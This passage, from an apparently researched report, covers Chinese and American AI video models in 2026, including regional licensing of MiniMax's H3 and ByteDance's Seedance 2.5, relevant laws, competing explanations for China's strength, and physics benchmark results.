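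ByteDance's face and deepfake checks also apply to customers who use Seedance 2.5 through the reseller Cloudflare. A film-maker in Los Angeles may be able to buy Seedance 2.5 clips but find that the service rejects a photograph of the lead actor, even with the actor's consent, unless the reseller offers a way to verify that consent.

| User's location | H3 through the API | H3 on the user's own machines | Seedance 2.5 |
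|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Yes, under the Community License | Yes, in ByteDance's own apps |
| United States | Yes | Only with a separate licence | Through resellers; own-app access unclear |
| EU, UK, South Korea | Yes | Only with a separate licence | Resellers are the likeliest route; own-app access unclear |

### The law in the excluded territories

**European Union.** The AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. H3 probably counts as such a model, because the European Commission's guidance includes text-to-video models trained with enough computing power. MiniMax's *Transparency* page links to a summary for its language model M3 but not to one for H3. The Act also requires machine-readable marks on generated video and disclosure of deepfakes. The version adopted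 in 2024 set those duties to start on 2 August 2026, one day before MiniMax released H3's weights, though the Commission later proposed more time for systems already on the market. Supplying a model through an API can trigger the same duties, so MiniMax can't avoid them just by withholding the weights. Publishing a summary of H3's training data could also be awkward for MiniMax while the studios are suing over training.

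**United Kingdom.** Britain has no general AI law like the EU's. Its copyright law allows copying for computer analysis only in non-commercial research, so a company that trained a commercial model there on unlicensed films would have a weak defence. A company that trained its model abroad is in a stronger position. In November 2025, the High Court ruled in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs, because they didn't store the photographs. Getty sought to appeal. If the ruling stands, publishing H3's weights in Britain may be less risky than MiniMax's caution suggests.

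South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires companies to tell users when a service uses generative AI and to label the results, with clear notice for realistic fakes. Large foreign providers must appoint a local representative. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. A company that hosts the model can manage labelling, although MiniMax could reasonably worry about who would be responsible for labels once other people run H3.

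The United States has no general federal law governing video-generation models. Copyright law covers both training and the resulting clips, but the courts haven't settled how fair use applies to models like H3. A federal law prohibits publishing intimate deepfakes without consent, and some states protect people's voices and likenesses. The studios' lawsuit is a much more immediate problem for MiniMax than any of these rules, but the May ruling didn't order the company to withdraw a model or block American users.

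None of these rules bans publishing a video model's weights. MiniMax fears what people might do with the weights and how regulators or courts might then treat the company. That fear is well founded in the United States, where three large studios are already suing. MiniMax hasn't named a rule that releasing H3 would break in the other three territories.

### What a lead is worth to customers abroad

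A top-ranked model is no use to customers in a large market where it is unavailable. H3 is less restricted than that, since American advertisers can buy the same hosted clips as Brazilian ones. They can probably use Seedance 2.5 too. For people who just want a finished video, the Chinese models compete directly with Google's.

The restrictions matter much more to customers who want to run or train the model themselves. A studio in London or Seoul can't rely on H3's ordinary licence to keep unreleased footage on its own machines or train the model on its own characters, which are among the main benefits of open weights. MiniMax's API terms also let it use customers' material to improve its services, which could rule out the hosted version for a confidential project.

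A separate licence can solve this problem for some companies. The American company fal.ai presumably had MiniMax's permission to build H3 Max. But a customer who depends on such permission has less security than one using a model with a permissive licence, and may need legal advice before generating any video.

Hosted access isn't guaranteed either. If the studios win the order they want, MiniMax may have to filter Hailuo heavily or stop offering it in the United States. Heavier filtering would make some legitimate jobs harder, as Seedance 2.5's refusals already do. A customer planning a year of work has reason to prefer a slightly worse model with fewer legal problems, especially when the best Chinese and American models are as close as they were in the autumn's blind votes.

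## Explanations for China's strength in video generation

By the autumn, Google ranked roughly level with the best Chinese models in blind votes. But many Chinese companies have models near the top and few American ones do, which is harder to explain. This pattern predates both the July launches and the end of Sora, as The Information's count from August 2025 showed. The *Financial Times* report that FT中文网 carried in May 2026 mentions most of the usual explanations.

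### Footage from short-video apps

The *Financial Times* gives most weight to training data. ByteDance and Kuaishou train their models on the enormous libraries of short video that their apps collect, while competitors can't scrape video as easily as text. Tilly Zhang, a technology analyst at the research firm Gavekal, calls this a "data barrier" in *That video on your phone might be made in China*, which the Greek newspaper *To Vima* took from the *Wall Street Journal*. Zhang also notes that the platforms' footage comes with labels. Asia Society adds that Chinese platforms release products quickly and retrain their models on data about what people watch.

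If this were the main cause, companies with short-video apps should beat companies without them. MiniMax has no such app, yet H3 was level with Seedance 2.5 in October for image-to-video with sound. Its lead over Kuaishou's Kling 3.0 Pro implied that voters would prefer H3 about 69% of the time. Black Forest Labs, whose model was almost level with H3, doesn't own a video platform either.

Google fits the theory better, since it owns YouTube, and experts told the *Financial Times* that YouTube footage gives Veo an edge. But that means data explains why owners of big video platforms do well in both countries, not why China has an advantage. Meta is also a problem for the theory, because it owns Instagram and Facebook but had no model in the top ten for text-to-video in August 2026.

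MiniMax spends a lot of computation on captions, so better descriptions may have made up for its smaller supply of footage. A model might learn less about camera movement from a hundred million phone clips with titles like "Monday mood" than from a much smaller set with precise captions. ByteDance could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing how much of Seedance's training footage came from Douyin, or by training two otherwise identical models, one with Douyin footage and one without.

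### Copyrighted films and programmes

Some experts told the *Financial Times* that Chinese groups had been more aggressive in obtaining copyrighted material. Asia Society suggests that weak enforcement against piracy in China may give developers more footage to train on, at lower cost and with less trouble. Asia Society cites a 2025 report by the US Trade Representative on Chinese piracy, but cautions that the report doesn't establish what any particular model was trained on.

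If a model generates a clip of a famous character, that is evidence that the character appeared in its training data. The Next Web notes that this makes it harder for makers of video models to hide their training material than it is for chatbot makers. But the clip doesn't show whether the developer copied whole films or only trailers and fan uploads. Hollywood studios allege that MiniMax trained on their films, and no court has yet decided whether it did.

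The claim that Chinese companies copy more than American ones lacks a comparison to support it. Asia Society says that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI all let users generate copyrighted characters when they first released image and video models. Bloomberg Opinion columnist Thorbecke has called on companies in both countries to address where their training data comes from and who has the rights to it.

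Midjourney doesn't fit this explanation well. The same studios accuse this American company of the same conduct, yet it had no video model in the August top ten. So training on films without permission, if it happened, isn't enough to produce a leading model. A fair comparison would require access to the training data for Midjourney, Seedance, H3 and Google's models.

### Fewer refused requests

Ben Chiang of Director AI, the short-drama start-up, told the *Financial Times* that American tools would "constantly run into errors" and reject requests without a proper explanation. He also thinks stricter controls often made the results less realistic. Several other developers and creators said looser restrictions made Chinese models easier to use.

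This is a good reason for a studio to switch supplier, but it explains little about the blind votes, because people can't vote on a clip that the service refused to make. If content controls were the main difference, American models should have done well in the votes and badly with customers. In June, Google's best-ranked text-to-video model was far behind the leaders, so its weakness went beyond refusals. George Won, a film-maker in Tbilisi, also praised Seedance 2.0 for keeping a character's face and the lighting steady during fast camera moves, when most models start to wobble.

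ByteDance's controls have since become strict enough to weaken the argument. *WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested video models on robot scenes, and Seedance 2.0's API rejected seven of the inputs because it detected human faces. On the SuperCLUE benchmark, Google's Omni 1.1 Flash and Seedance 2.5 both lost points for blocked tasks. Seedance 2.0 was also hard to buy in the spring. ByteDance asked some American clients to pay about $2 million up front, according to the *Financial Times*, and some users went to resellers such as BeHooked instead.

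A tester could measure the effect properly by sending the same few hundred lawful requests to every service, publishing the refusal rates, and putting the resulting clips to a blind vote.

### Dramas and online shops

Chinese developers also have demanding customers nearby. To Vima describes a studio in Hangzhou where Shao Zhikun's team of 60 uses ByteDance's tools to make 100 short dramas a month. Each drama costs from a few hundred dollars to more than $10,000, and one or two hits cover the cost of the rest. The team generates still images first, because they are cheaper, and uses them to guide the video. Studios like this generate many clips and will quickly find a model's faults.

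Online shops are another source of demand. *Why is China's Video AI Industry So Good?* (Tech Buzz China, 2026) calls e-commerce the "most grounded use case" for Chinese video models. Vincent Yang, whose company Firework supplies video technology to shopping sites, told the *Financial Times* that one retailer had asked for 100,000 product videos.

Kling and Seedance reportedly earn at least half of their revenue abroad, which is evidence against the idea that home demand built the Chinese lead. Zeng Yushen, who runs Kling's global operations, said in the spring that 70% of Kling's revenue came from abroad and that the United States was a major market. Overseas customers account for half of Seedance's revenue, according to TechNode's *Overseas markets reportedly account for half of Seedance revenue* (2026), which cites the Chinese outlet 36Kr.

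Domestic customers could still have mattered more at the beginning, before foreign sales grew. But the models also helped create this market, since studios could not make dramas so cheaply until the models were good enough. Revenue by country and customer type since 2024 would help show whether the market or the good models came first.

Domestic demand is also a weak explanation for the number of Chinese companies making video models. A July column on DoNews cites an estimate that Seedance took more than 80% of daily spending in the market and Kling about 14%. If that is even roughly right, very little spending was left for other companies, and the smaller ones must have depended on investors or richer parent companies.

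The drama market may be weakening. In September, TMTPost published an article headlined *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价* ("AI short-drama market peaks, Seedance starts cutting prices"). If domestic demand drives China's progress in video generation, that progress should slow in 2027.

### Computing power for language models

Generating a video can take hundreds of times as much computing power as generating a chatbot's text answer, according to To Vima. An American laboratory that can sell coding tools therefore gives up a lot of revenue when it uses its chips for video. Asia Society argues that the United States put its money, prestige and policy attention into language models and coding, often as a route to artificial general intelligence, while Chinese companies concentrated on practical uses. In a research note that DoNews cites, the Chinese broker GF Securities (广发证券) also says that large foreign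 companies have shifted resources towards coding and slowed their work on video.

OpenAI, which closed Sora largely to free computing power, fits this explanation well. Google doesn't fit the broker's version, because it has just as much reason to favour language models but kept improving its video models and led the text-to-video votes by August. Its recovery suggests that an American company with enough chips and footage can compete at the top when it chooses to.

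This explanation fits Runway and Luma less well. They specialise in video and have no big chatbot business competing for their chips, yet their models in the August 2025 rankings were behind many Chinese ones. ByteDance, Alibaba and MiniMax also develop language models, so they face the same choice as OpenAI, with fewer advanced chips. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese industry building around limits on computing power. Cheaper energy may help a little, since it lowers the cost of running a trained model.

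OpenAI's reported plan to revive Sora could help test these explanations. If a new Sora gets plenty of computing power and quickly reaches the top of the blind votes, OpenAI's absence was mainly a matter of priorities. If it struggles, the experience that Chinese teams gained in the meantime probably matters more.

Company priorities best explain why so few American companies compete in video generation, because they account for OpenAI's exit and are consistent with Google's return. None of the five explanations fits MiniMax well. It has no short-video platform, has much less money than ByteDance or Google, and spends some of that money on language models. Its success is probably due more to research decisions, such as training on many tasks at once and using very detailed captions.

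### Cultural influence

Asia Society argues that a Chinese lead in video tools could shift cultural influence away from the United States. Hollywood spread American values and tastes for a century because few others could make expensive-looking films and distribute them worldwide. Generated video makes such films much cheaper. If creators everywhere settle on Chinese tools, Chinese companies would supply the default means of telling stories, even if Hollywood keeps making good films.

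The argument is strongest outside rich countries. Video reaches people who can't read well, and anyone can copy an open model, while some American companies block their tools in certain places. Popular tools also attract tutorials and add-ons, which bring in more users. One Chinese food company used ByteDance's tools to make absurd martial-arts parodies advertising its marinated duck. The clips drew billions of views on Chinese social media, and fans made their own versions. Ten years ago, a small advertiser could hardly have competed with film studios for that kind of attention.

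But a company that makes a video tool doesn't control the stories people tell with it. Kling made the American biblical series *House of David* cheaper to produce. The first season used generative AI, including Kling, in 73 of its 850 visual-effects shots, and the second season had more than four times as many AI shots. Much of the shift that Asia Society predicts comes from cheaper production, not from where the model was made, so it would also happen if everyone used Google's tools.

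A toolmaker could influence stories more directly through what it refuses to generate, or through the faces, clothes and streets its model supplies when a prompt is vague. Researchers could check this by giving Chinese and American models the same vague prompts, such as "a wedding" or "a hero", and comparing the results. Asia Society offers no such evidence.

Creators can also switch models easily. 钛媒体 reports that the reseller Higgsfield offers Veo, Kling and Seedance side by side. Its customers use Higgsfield as their default tool and can replace the Chinese models in it with others.

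### From video to world models

*What are AI 'world models'* (Chang, 2026) describes world models as AI systems that predict how an environment will respond to an action before anyone takes it. In the column that The Next Web discusses, Thorbecke argues that video models are an early form of world model. To make a convincing clip, a model must represent motion, cause and effect to some degree, and a robot or self-driving car needs the same knowledge to plan its next move. China already builds most of the world's humanoid robots, so it could gain far more from better world models than from better advertisements.

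Some people in the industry agree. Runway's chief executive, Cris Valenzuela, told Thorbecke that moving from video to world models was a natural progression, and Runway already sells a simulator to robotics and self-driving companies. Chen Jianyu, founder of the Chinese humanoid-robot company Robot Era, argues that robots can learn more intuitively from models trained on video than from systems built mainly on language, according to China.org.cn's *Robot Era founder backs world models as embodied AI race heats up* (2026).

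However, H3 and Seedance 2.5 produce one plausible continuation of a scene, while a robot has to compare the consequences of several possible actions, such as closing its gripper two centimetres further to the left. Developers are building separate systems for this. GWM Worlds 2, listed on Runway's *Research Papers* page for September 2026, generates continuous video that responds to typed actions and camera movements. Olson (2026) noted in *ChatGPT and Claude?* that Nvidia, Alibaba and Tencent all released world models within two weeks in April.

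China's main advantage in world models may be its data about the physical world rather than a lead in video. Digital Today's *Why China leads in world models* credits the country's ability to collect this data on a large scale, and mentions recordings from roads, factories and warehouses. Dance clips and short dramas are a poor substitute for such recordings.

### What physics tests find

A video can look right but get the physics wrong. According to The Next Web, OpenAI's research on Sora found that large video models learned to keep objects consistent in three dimensions but made mistakes with simple events such as shattering glass. Researchers have since begun to measure such errors directly.

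In *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including both of those launched on 31 July. For each of 40 experiments, they had each model generate four clips from an opening image and a prompt. Software then tracked the objects and checked their movement against a physical law.

The tests use ratios because a generated clip has no known scale. For example, a ball thrown at 45 degrees with speed v reaches a height of v²/4g and lands v²/g away, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The height should therefore be a quarter of the distance, regardless of the ball's speed or its size on screen.

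The total score for a clip is

S = 0.15C + 0.85P,

where C measures whether the objects and events stay consistent and P measures the physics, both out of 100. P counts only if C is at least 80.

| Experiment | Correct result | Seedance 2.5 | H3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water in connected vessels | The levels match | 97.01 | 98.16 |
| Free fall | Distance grows with the square of time | 29.50 | 25.84 |
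| Collision of equal masses | Total momentum stays the same | 25.37 | 26.06 |
| Floating ice melts | The water level stays the same | 95.61 | 0.00 |
| Floating ice with a stone inside melts | The water level falls | 15.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 40 | | 57.76 | 54.89 |

Seedance 2.5 and H3 came first and second, well ahead of Nvidia's Cosmos 3 Super at 42.46. The free-fall scores are even worse than they look, because every clip passed the consistency check, which alone contributed 12 to 15 points. That leaves a physics score of only 17 to 21 out of 100 for Seedance 2.5 and 13 to 16 for H3. The ball stayed intact and fell, but it didn't accelerate properly. All eight models scored zero for physics on the test of ice with a stone in it.

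The measurements seem sound, because computer animations with correct physics scored 97.53 on average. But when Gao and colleagues compared pairs of clips, their software matched a human judge's ranking 52% of the time, while human judges agreed with each other 57% of the time.

Google's models did no better on a similar test. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, had models animate two objects that should obey the same law. Two blocks of different mass on identical ramps should reach the bottom together, for example. If a and b are the two measurements, the score is

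1 − |a − b| / (|a| + |b|).

If one block arrives after 20 frames and the other after 30, the score is 1 − 10/50, or 0.8. The same group had reported in 2025 that objects in generated videos fall too slowly.

Across eight phenomena, Alibaba's older open model Wan2.2-14B averaged 0.419, Google's Omni 0.409 and Veo 3.1 0.379. These gaps are much smaller than the variation between phenomena. Omni scored 0.852 on the sliding blocks but 0.054 on momentum. All six models scored about 0.8 on VBench, a standard measure of visual quality, so VBench did not detect these failures.

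Gao and colleagues left out Google's models, and Thozhiyoor and colleagues left out H3 and Seedance, so neither test can establish whether China or the United States is ahead in physical understanding.

The robot scenes in *WorldPhy* offer better support for Thorbecke. Kling 3.0, H3 and Seedance 2.0 came first, second and third of 13 models, all with more than 6.5 points out of 7, though Google was again absent. Their weakest areas were contact between objects and how unsupported objects behave, both of which a robot has to learn. Between 14% and 17% of the leaders' clips broke the rules of contact, for instance by showing an object moving before the gripper touched it. Those percentages are rough because Chu and colleagues used an automatic judge that matched human ratings of contact only about 70% of the time.

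Physics scores depend heavily on how the test works. WorldModelBench's physics test checks for five kinds of visible violation. Kling 2.6 scored 5 out of 5 on it and Veo 3 scored 4.80, according to Alibaba's *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026). In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) audited another widely used test, which compares generated clips with recordings of real experiments. They corrected unclear prompts and irrelevant movement in the recordings, and changed the scoring. The resulting change in the ranking of six models was about equivalent to four of the 15 possible pairs swapping order.

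In September, the best of 17 models scored 45.5% on the corrected test, according to *StrucPhysVideo* (2026), the paper that introduced that model. A score of 100% would mean matching the original recording as closely as a second take of the same experiment does. Two existing models improved when the researchers retrained them with captions that described the physics of each clip, so some of the weakness comes from how developers describe their footage, which they can change. Even so, Chinese entrepreneurs at a Bilibili forum in the autumn conceded that world models were still far from ready for industry, according to Yicai Global's *World Models Are Still Far From Industrial Use* (2026).
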